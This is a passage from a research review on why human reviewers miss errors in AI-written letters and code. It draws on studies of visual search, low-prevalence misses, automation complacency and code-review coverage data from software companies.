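Students spent about 11% longer on high-priority fixes and looked more at the tests, while for low-priority fixes they looked more at the methods concerned. They also rated the high-priority fixes as better work, although the code was the same. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on high-priority fixes, but with only 222 reviews, the difference could easily be due to chance. The author's seniority made no clear difference to time, accuracy or acceptance, though it changed which parts of the code the students looked at.

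The two significant results only just reached significance, and Yabesi and colleagues tested many measures. One passage in their methods section also describes a different experiment, with GitHub Copilot, so some caution about the details is warranted.

### File order and earlier comments

Code review tools usually list files alphabetically, so the order is a poor guide to where the errors are. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Enrico Fregnan and colleagues studied more than 200,000 sets of changes to popular Java projects. Files near the top of the list received more comments than later ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the number of added lines.

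More comments don't necessarily mean more errors found, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 106 participants reviewed code with two planted defects in different files. For one defect, the file's position made no difference. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when the file came last instead of first. If half of reviewers would find the defect in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last.

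Position probably affects attention in more than one way. The first file is prominent, and reviewers get tired, run out of time or decide they have seen enough. An error's chance of being missed can therefore depend on its file's name. Only one of the two defects showed the effect, so some errors seem much easier than others to overlook at the end of a list.

Comments by earlier reviewers are another visible cue. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Davide Spadini and colleagues asked 85 developers to review code that contained bugs, and showed some of them an existing comment about one bug. Those who saw the comment were more likely to find another bug of the same type, but only if it was a type that reviewers don't normally look for. They were no worse at finding other types of bug.

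This is evidence that attention to one category does not always come at the expense of the others. The comment reminded reviewers to make a check they would otherwise have skipped, and the check apparently took little attention away from the rest of the review. The comment also helped with a kind of error that repeats, whereas a comment about a scattered error would not help reviewers find the next one.

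### Marks on medical images

Medical imaging offers the most direct test of whether attention to what stands out makes people miss the rest. *Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on an image for a radiologist to inspect. Researchers can choose which abnormalities get a mark and measure how often people miss the others.

In 2012, Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tested how computer-aided detection (CAD) affects visual search. In two laboratory experiments, 47 people without medical training searched noisy images for a target while an eye tracker followed their gaze. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the similar-looking distractors. In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be, and people who had them were better overall at telling whether a target was present. But they missed unmarked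 targets more often than people who searched equivalent images without any marks, and they looked at a smaller part of each image. In the second, the system gave information about what an item was instead of where to look, and neither the benefit nor the drawback was clear.

The comparison with people who had no marks is needed because unmarked targets may be harder to see. The unmarked targets here were equivalent to those in the other condition, so the marks themselves must have caused the additional misses.

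Whether marks do more good than harm depends on how many targets they cover. If marks cover a share m of the targets, raise the chance of finding a marked one by a and lower the chance of finding an unmarked one by b, the net gain is

ma − (1 − m)b.

When marks cover 75% of the targets, people find fewer in total only if the loss on each unmarked target is more than three times the gain on each marked one. People can therefore miss more of the unmarked targets and still find more overall with the marks, so, as with Koopman's rule, neglect of the unmarked part doesn't by itself prove that attention is going to the wrong place.

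In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested marks on breast x-rays with 20 students per experiment. After some training, each student viewed 1,000 images in a session, and 100 of the images contained a cancer. In the standard condition, the marks were red boxes that appeared with the image.

| What the student saw | With a cancer | Without a cancer | Share with a cancer |
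|---|---|---|---|
| Image with a mark | 80 | 225 | 26% |
| Image without a mark | 20 | 675 | 3% |

An image with a mark was about nine times as likely to contain a cancer, so the students had good reason to take marks seriously. But the mark was in the right place for only 60 of the 100 cancers. For another 20 it was elsewhere on the image, and the remaining 20 had no mark.

In the first experiment, students missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. Across all three cases, they missed 26% of the cancers when the boxes appeared automatically. They also reported a cancer in 30% of the images that had none.

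A missing box and a misplaced box seem to cause different mistakes. Kunar separately measured how well the students could tell images with a cancer from those without (their *sensitivity*) and how much evidence they needed before they reported a cancer (their *criterion*). The students needed the most evidence when there was no box, as if its absence suggested that the image was clear. Their sensitivity was lowest when the box was in the wrong place, as one would expect if the box drew their eyes away from the cancer.

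The miss rate for misplaced boxes may also be too low, because the students only had to say whether an image contained a cancer, not where it was. A student who mistook the area inside a misplaced box for a cancer, and never saw the real one, would count as correct. This may partly explain why misplaced boxes led to fewer misses than missing boxes.

### Does a mark catch the eye or give false comfort?

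If the problem is that red boxes draw attention before people have formed their own view, showing the boxes later should help. In Kunar's second experiment, students judged each image without a box, then saw every image again, with its box if it had one. They missed fewer cancers than when the boxes were shown from the start, especially when a box was in the wrong place, and raised no more false alarms. This fits the salience explanation, but the second look at every image could have helped by itself.

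When students in the first experiment could ask for the boxes after their first answer, they did so on only 34% of the images. They missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%), but had fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

Other evidence suggests that expectations about the marks affect how people search. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people searched an image before any marks appeared. Those who knew that marks would follow covered less of the image than people who searched without CAD. The marks could not have drawn their attention away, because none were on the screen yet. The searchers apparently looked less carefully the first time because they relied on the software to find what they had missed.

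In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) varied how well a salient cue predicted the target. When the cue was usually right, people stopped searching early the times it was wrong, and missed more targets. An equally visible cue that predicted the target poorly didn't have this effect. A salient cue therefore ends a search early only when people also have reason to believe it has shown them what they were looking for.

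If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, a filter with a good record may reduce their scrutiny of unflagged letters more than a poor one would. Some of that reduction is reasonable, since a better filter leaves fewer errors in the unflagged pile. But reviewers who see only how often the flags are right can easily make the mistake of cutting their scrutiny by more than the errors have fallen.

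However, these findings from images may not apply to letters or code. Kunar's students were beginners, and she created the cancer images by pasting copies of cancers from four real cases onto healthy images. She also discarded 14% of the data from her first experiment, mostly very fast or very slow responses. Experts may respond differently. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports on an eye-tracking study of colon scans, in which marks drew readers' attention to growths sooner but also led them to spend longer on each scan. A radiologist can see a whole x-ray at a glance, while a reviewer has to read a letter or a program to notice most of its errors.

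### What reviewers say they look for

Practitioners have reported which signs they believe matter when they choose among AI-written code changes. In 2026, Rahman, Alam and colleagues published both the report on trust that summarized the label experiments and *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which covers how reviewers decide what to review. Both describe 239 practitioners from 31 countries, with matching figures for recruitment and experience, so they appear to come from the same survey and should count as one piece of evidence.

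Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written change, 66.5% of respondents said they want the automatic tests to pass, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review, chosen by 64.9%, was a vague or generic AI-written description. About half postpone or skip a very large change that nobody has split up, or one that alters the program's behavior without adding tests. Only 8.4% said they try to review every change regardless of such signs.

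Reviewers can quickly check for signs such as passing tests, a clear description and a named owner, most of which are visible before anyone reads the code closely. These signs help reviewers judge how carefully the submitter has worked. But a change that has all of them can still contain a wrong assumption, and AI tools have made polished descriptions easy to produce. If reviewers relax once a change passes these first checks, they are most likely to miss errors in the changes that look well prepared.

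The type of change also matters. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing respondents would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its tests. For simple cleanup, 86.2% were willing when a person had written the change and 73.6% when an AI had. The gap was largest for refactoring, which is meant to reorganize code without changing its behavior. There, the share fell from 52.3% to 19.7%. For security-sensitive code, hardly anyone was willing, whether a person or an AI had written it. The question about AI code always came second and asked specifically about further explanation from a human, so the true effect of authorship may be smaller than these gaps.

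Once a review is under way, respondents reported that they check AI-written code differently and are quicker to block it.

| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| The size of the change affects my trust | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| I run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Tests of the risky behavior are what most often satisfies me | 41.0% | 23.8% |
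| My own reasoning through critical cases is what most often satisfies me | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I block approval if I can't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| I stop if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers say they use tests more for AI-written code but are less satisfied by them. Rahman and colleagues point out that these answers are compatible, because a test can help someone investigate a change without being enough to approve it. Respondents chose about the same number of checking methods for both kinds of code, so they seem to redirect their effort more than they add to it. Many technical reasons for stopping a review were also equally common, such as missing or weak tests, which would stop about 47% of respondents in either case.

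### Where reports and behavior part

The survey respondents say they turn to the tests when an AI has written the code, and on this point their answers match what Bertram and colleagues saw when they tracked reviewers' eyes.

The evidence on approval conflicts. In the survey, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes, but in Singh's experiment the label had no clear effect on what developers accepted. Part of the gap may come from how the studies were set up. The survey asked the same people about human and AI code in turn, which encourages them to contrast the two, whereas each of Singh's developers saw only one kind of label. Respondents were also thinking of whole projects, where they may know the author and can ask about the change, while Singh's developers judged a single revision.

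People also misjudge how labels affect them, sometimes underestimating the effect and sometimes overestimating it. Of Khojah's 32 participants, 20 said that they reviewed labeled and unlabeled code in the same way, but they still tended to give the labeled passages a quick extra look. Others believed that they had read the labeled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they had spent longer on it. In Yabesi's experiment, 68% of the students said that urgency had no influence on whether they accepted a fix. The acceptance rates were consistent with this, but the students spent longer on the urgent fixes and rated them more highly.

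A manager who asks reviewers what they pay attention to will therefore learn more about their intentions than about their reading. Review logs would show how long each person had a change open, but in Khojah's experiment even an accurate record of time would not have distinguished longer reading from closer reading. Checking whether the additional attention catches errors requires knowing where the errors are.

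## Why are rare, scattered and inconsistent errors missed?

Experimenters who plant errors know where every one is. Their studies show that people miss many errors even in cases they have opened and looked at, so a small review budget that leaves some cases unread can't explain all the misses. Most of this evidence comes from studies of people searching images, and much less from studies of people reviewing AI output.

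### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects, a little like an airport x-ray of a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

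When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. At miss rates of 7% for common tools and 30% for rare ones, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 common tools but only 3 of 10 rare ones. An office that gets a better model will therefore probably release fewer errors, even though its reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors the model still makes.

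### Seeing less well or demanding more evidence

People might miss rare targets because they see them less well, or because they see them equally well but want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations by measuring sensitivity for the first and criterion for the second. Kunar used the same two measures in her study of marks on breast x-rays.

The theory assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Suppose sound letters score 0 on average and faulty letters score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The reviewer flags any letter that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 1, halfway between the averages, the reviewer misses 16% of the faulty letters and wrongly flags 16% of the sound ones. The miss rate can rise from there in two ways:

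- The reviewer raises the threshold to 1.5. Misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%.
- The reviewer sees less well, so that faulty letters score only 1 on average, and moves the threshold to 0.5 to keep it halfway. Misses and false alarms both rise to 31%.

The miss rate is the same in both cases, so only the false alarms show what has changed. Researchers calculate sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, from the share of targets found, H, and the share of false alarms, F:

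d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A positive c means the person leans toward saying nothing is wrong.

Rarity mainly changes the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, was only 0.13 lower, with an interval that includes zero. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than estimated, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which is a sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with enough data to include.

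A stricter criterion can be sensible. Let p be the prevalence, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost is lowest when

c = (1/d′) ln[(1 − p)A / (pM)].

The table applies this to 1,000 letters, 10 of them faulty, with d′ = 2.

| Threshold | Faulty letters missed | Sound letters flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 157 | 159 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 66 | 69 |
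| 3.3 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold is 3.3, at which the reviewer lets nine of the ten faulty letters through. A threshold of 1 is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Employers who want reviewers to catch rare errors therefore have to accept many false alarms, unless they can make errors easier to see.

### Are the misses just hasty key presses?

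After hundreds of images without a target, people may press the "no target" key out of habit and notice the target a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* by asking 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects. Half of them could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next image.

| Images with a tool | Missed, no corrections possible | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
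|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who could correct themselves caught many of their misses, and rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect on their final answers. But they still missed 10% of the rarest tools, compared with 4% of the common ones. The experiment had ten people in each group and only 20 tools in the rarest condition, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

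Wolfe's group had also tried penalizing people for answering too fast. People slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that these people might have slowed down only by starting each search later. In 2015, however, Hout and colleagues published evidence that failures of perception also contribute to the misses.

Haste is less likely to explain missed errors when reviewers work slowly and carefully. Fleck and Mitroff note that people who read x-rays typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on each, whereas participants in their experiment took less than three seconds per image. A reviewer approving one-line requests from an agent is closer to those participants than a doctor reading a long letter is.

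*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect on experts at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing that they were in a study.

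The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. All six readers in the later session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, but this difference could be due to chance.

Putting these rates into the formulas gives a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the later session. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8, so the radiologists may have seen the cancers less well there. The figures are rough, partly because each radiologist saw only some of the cases in the clinic.

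The study can't fully separate the effect of rarity from the effects of other differences between a clinic and an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they believed a real patient was waiting. The study is still the best evidence that experts miss rare targets even when they take their time.

### When people widen the category instead

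In 2018, David Levari and co-authors reported the opposite effect. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots fell from 50% to 6% of the total, people began to call more of the purplish dots blue. People also judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more of the borderline research proposals to be unethical when unethical proposals became rare.

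Feedback seems to determine which effect appears. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot task online with 60 people and analyzed the results of 51. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. Blue dots made up half of the first 200 dots and a tenth of the next 400. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue once blue became rare, and missed some of the clearest blue dots. Without feedback, they called more dots blue.

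Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to correct whatever looks wrong in their answers. Without feedback, they notice only that they have often said "not blue", and may conclude that they have become too strict. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become stricter.

A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, but people who had just finished the task with feedback did not widen the category afterward. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every answer was also associated with a larger shift toward strictness. They conclude that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in jobs where people get little feedback.

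Reviewers of AI output seldom find out what they missed. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake ID checks, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answers were already known.

But people also become stricter about what they count as a target when they know that targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people were told how common abnormal blood cells were and got no feedback, yet still showed the low-prevalence effect. The radiologists in the mammogram study also knew from experience that cancers are rare. A reviewer who has heard that a drafting tool is 99% accurate is in much the same position.

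People in the 2025 experiment got no information about how common the abnormal cells were. Without feedback, neither novices nor experts showed much effect. With feedback, both became stricter about calling a cell abnormal, though the experts less so. Novices who started with feedback stayed strict through all 120 images of the next part, even though half of the cells were abnormal again. Reviewers who move from a reliable tool to a worse one may also keep passing too much until someone tells them about the change.

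At work, reviewers may also hear mainly about their false alarms, because a colleague who receives a needless query will probably complain. That would give reviewers a reason to require more evidence before flagging an error, though this is an inference. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues wrote that the effects of intermittent feedback were unknown.

Reviewers most reliably widen a category of error when it has no clear standard, so they are more likely to widen "unprofessional tone" than "wrong dose". As a tool improves, a reviewer without feedback may start correcting phrases they would once have accepted, leaving less time to check doses.

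### Rare kinds of error

Errors can be fairly common overall even when each kind is very rare. If 5% of an office's letters contain an error, the cause could be one recurring fault or 50 unrelated faults that each affect 0.1% of letters.

In the phone game Airport Scanner, players search luggage for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These figures come from *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a study that drew on millions of searches. The rarest items may also have differed from common ones in other ways, such as how easy they were to recognize.

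Scattered errors are also hard to describe in advance. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When only a fifth of the targets came from the broad categories, people missed 37.5% of those targets and 5% of the specific ones. A reviewer checking for "anything wrong with this letter" is searching for a very broad category, unlike one checking for "a dose that differs from the record".

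None of these experiments compared how well people detect clustered and scattered AI errors when both are equally common. A direct test would give reviewers two batches with the same number of equally visible errors, which all come from one fault in the first batch and are unrelated in the second. Without such a test, the claim that people miss scattered errors more often depends on evidence from other kinds of search.

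### Stopping after the first find

Finding one error can make people less likely to find another in the same case. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, and psychologists call the missed items subsequent search misses. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added an artificial nodule to chest x-rays that already showed another abnormality. Radiologists then found fewer of the original abnormalities.

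After finding one error, reviewers may stop looking because they feel they have done their job, or they may look mainly for similar errors. Keeping the first error in mind may also use up some of their attention. A doctor who finds a wrong appointment date in a letter might check the other dates carefully but overlook an incorrect allergy.

*Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* distinguishes subsequent search misses, where finding one target leads people to miss another, from missed incidental findings, where a radiologist looking for one disease overlooks signs of another. An incidental finding can be missed even when it is the only thing wrong with an image. To show that a first find caused a miss, researchers have to compare how often people find the same target with and without that first find.

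The effect may also be weaker in code review. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, developers who saw a comment about one bug were no worse at finding other types of bug. But they had not found the first bug themselves, so they may have had less reason to feel finished.

### Long sessions and wandering minds

Attention also declines over a session. In a 1948 study, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

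*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments, which use brief signals, from screening, where an image stays until the reader moves on. A letter also stays in view, so reviewers who lose concentration can reread a paragraph, provided they notice the lapse.

Reviewers may miss rare errors because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to this, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. This is compatible with much of the evidence that people apply a stricter criterion when targets are rare. Someone who answers "nothing there" whenever their mind wanders will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, so on average they will seem to demand more evidence before reporting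 a target.

*Errors in visual search* suggests that misses of clearly visible targets may be close to random, and that little except more time and attention will prevent them. People miss hard-to-see targets more consistently. A second reading may therefore catch an obvious typo that the first missed, but be less likely to catch a subtle error.

### Trust in a reliable machine

When people monitor a machine that is usually right, they may check it less than even its low error rate warrants. Psychologists call this *complacency*. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts are also prone to it, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

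In a key 1993 experiment, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. Those whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People did much better when watching the system was their only task. A doctor who reads drafts between appointments may therefore be more prone to complacency than someone who only reviews.

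A 2022 experiment suggests that a better AI system can make this problem worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the weaker AI.

### How AI errors are distributed

How much these weaknesses matter depends partly on whether a model repeats its errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to fail erratically. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

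error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that is consistent, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if all errors are consistent and approaches 1 as they become entirely inconsistent.

For a simple pass-or-fail check that a model fails with probability r, the squared bias is r² and the variance is r(1 − r). They add up to r, so error-incoherence, the variance's share of that total, is 1 − r. Suppose two drafting tools each handle 100 kinds of request and make errors in 10% of their letters. Although their error rates are the same, error-incoherence is 0 if a tool always gets the same ten kinds wrong and 0.9 if it gets every kind wrong one time in ten.

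Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more inconsistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more steps. Harder questions usually take longer, but difficulty explained only part of this. Long attempts at a question were more inconsistent than short attempts at the same question, although they were about as accurate.

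Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, but this trend was noisy. Combining several answers to the same question made errors more consistent.

The measure can mislead about progress because it is a ratio. If a model's failure rate on a check falls from 50% to 10%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" while making fewer inconsistent errors for reviewers to find. The models tested date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

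The measure also doesn't show whether errors in different requests share a cause. A model that always misreads the name of one unusual drug makes a consistent error, but the error looks scattered to a reviewer who sees that drug only once a year.

### Why a spot check can mislead

One correct letter is good evidence that similar letters are free of an error that appears every time, but weak evidence against an error that appears only sometimes.

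Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the drafting tool has a fault that makes it omit a necessary blood test. Assume the fault affects each letter independently, and the reviewer will recognize the error in any letter that has it.

| How often the fault strikes | Chance that one letter looks fine despite the fault | Chance of a fault after one correct letter | Letters needed for a 95% chance of seeing the error |
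|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Half the time | 50% | 33% | 5 |
| One time in 10 | 90% | 47% | 29 |
| One time in 100 | 99% | 49.7% | 299 |

If a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a group of letters has a fault that affects one letter in ten, reading one correct letter should lower that estimate only to 47%. A reviewer who assumes the letters are all alike may instead stop checking the group after that one letter.

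The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a fix worked. If someone notices the missing blood test, changes the tool's instructions and runs the request again, the new letter has a 90% chance of being correct even if the change did nothing.

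## What gives way when AI output grows faster than human review?

Researchers running an experiment decide how many cases each person reviews, but at work the queue can keep growing, and the organization then has to decide what happens to the cases nobody has time to read. Most of the evidence on these decisions comes from software development, because code-hosting sites log every change, comment and approval.

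As the queue of AI output grows, reviewers can end up checking a smaller share of it or reading each item less closely. Either may let more errors through, but neither is proof that more got through. A company might skip only harmless changes, or it might open every change and still miss the errors in them.

### Coverage and depth at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged (added to the main program) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes. By the tenth month, output per active developer had doubled, and about 90% of changes carried a company label for AI authorship.

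The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

The table shows what happened to review. Its last two columns apply the shares to 100 changes at the start and 310 at the end, assuming both sets of figures have roughly the same starting point.

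| Type of review | Share at start | Share at end | Changes at start | Changes at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

The number of changes that people reviewed more than doubled, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A company that counted only completed reviews would have missed the second increase.

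Reviews also seem to have become less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had time for a fixed number of detailed reviews and to have approved the rest. But a silent approval looks the same in the log whether it followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong or a quick glance.

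Automated review may have made up for some of the loss. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects that regularly use AI reviewers. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted ones. Nobody adopted the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions, though some may have been right. A record that an AI reviewer commented on a change therefore doesn't show that anyone acted on the comment.

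### Longer waits for AI-written changes

He and colleagues also compared AI-labeled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the order to double output, the AI-labeled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They went through no more rounds of revision than the other changes, and people were just as likely to review them.

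The additional comments are compatible with the drop in commented reviews, because the drop is a decline over time across the whole company, while the 9% is a difference between two kinds of code change in the same month. Coverage apparently fell because the whole queue grew, not because reviewers neglected AI-written code in particular. However, the comparison can't establish that AI authorship caused the delay, because the AI label may go to particular kinds of work.

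Company-wide waiting times were misleading. The time within which 90% of merged changes were finished rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell again in early 2026. For changes that received a human review with comments, this time rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered mainly because more changes skipped detailed review, and late in the period the company began to approve some automatically.

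### What a flat revert rate can show

He et al. describe the merge rate and the revert rate as stable. A *revert* undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. The merge rate actually fell from 91% to 85%, but it is a poor measure of errors because it depends on how strict the reviewers are.

The revert rate is more useful because it reflects what people discover after the merge. Let e be the share of merged changes that contain an escaped error, n the chance that someone notices the error and traces it to the change, and u the chance that they undo the change instead of repairing it. If people revert changes only because of errors, the share they revert is

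e × n × u.

The share of changes that people revert can stay the same even when more errors escape review. Suppose 4% of changes contain an escaped error, and people trace half of those errors and revert half of the changes they trace them to. They then revert 1% of all changes. If the share with an escaped error doubles to 8% and the chance of tracing one halves to 25%, they still revert 1%. This could happen when people read less code, because reviewers sometimes notice an old error while checking a new change.

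The company's figure is also less direct than this formula because it doesn't link each revert to the change it undid. It gives only the share of all changes that were reverts, so it can't show whether people undid AI-written changes more often than others. When output is growing quickly, this share also looks lower because many reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there was less output.

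Even so, the flat rate is evidence against a surge in errors that break the product at once. Such errors are easy to notice, and undoing the change is often the quickest remedy, so a surge should have made reverts grow faster than changes overall. But He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 reverts per developer had risen to about 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. A missing security check that no attacker has found yet would not appear in either number.

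He and colleagues also looked for repairs soon after a merge. Developers who submitted AI-labeled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may simply have been busier. Over the longer term, bug fixes per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than changes overall. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old errors or more new errors were getting past review.

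### Why the weighting matters

This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and a target to meet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses data from 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI, and compares the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, about 17% of submitted changes carried traces of an AI tool, such as a standard footer. The true share is higher, since many uses of AI leave no trace.

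Throughout the study, people reviewed roughly 80% of the changes without AI traces. The rate for changes with AI traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting repositories by their number of core contributors removes this gap.

| Group | Review rate, each change counted equally | Review rate, weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI traces | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| AI traces | 71.2% | 78.1% |
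| Accounts with very many changes | 19.8% | 43.9% |

Suppose two projects have the same number of contributors. One merges 900 AI-written changes and 100 others, and its reviewers check 60% of each kind. The other merges 100 AI-written changes and 900 others, and its reviewers check 90% of each kind. Across both projects, reviewers check 63% of the AI-written changes and 87% of the others, although neither project treats AI-written code differently. Averaging the two projects' rates gives 75% for both kinds.

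The figure that counts every change shows how much AI-written code has reached users without human review. The weighted figure is better for judging whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently, because a few very active projects can't dominate it. Its two averages cover different sets of projects, since only some of the repositories had enough AI-written changes to include. Even so, the lack of a gap between them suggests that AI-written changes are concentrated in projects that review less of everything.

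The last row of the table covers 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one of the quarters studied. Bodkin and colleagues call them fleet operators, which suggests people running many AI agents, but they selected the accounts by volume alone and did not infer whether AI had written the changes. The review rate for these accounts' changes was already low in early 2024, at about 50%, and later fell below 30%. In repositories active throughout the study, it fell less, to a median of 40%.

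These 42 accounts' share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The published monthly counts imply that people reviewed 76% of all changes in early 2024 and 69% in the second quarter of 2026. Without these accounts, the rate would have been about 77% in both periods, so nearly all of the decline comes from a few very productive accounts.

Reviewers also left fewer comments per line, whether or not a change showed traces of AI. In early 2024, they left about 4 comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes without AI traces and 1.4 on changes with them. Much of this drop comes from longer changes, so it does not show that attention halved. By the same monthly counts, the average reviewed change without AI traces grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. Reviewed changes with AI traces averaged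 about 770 lines and also received 1.1 comments. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers may have good reason to skip.

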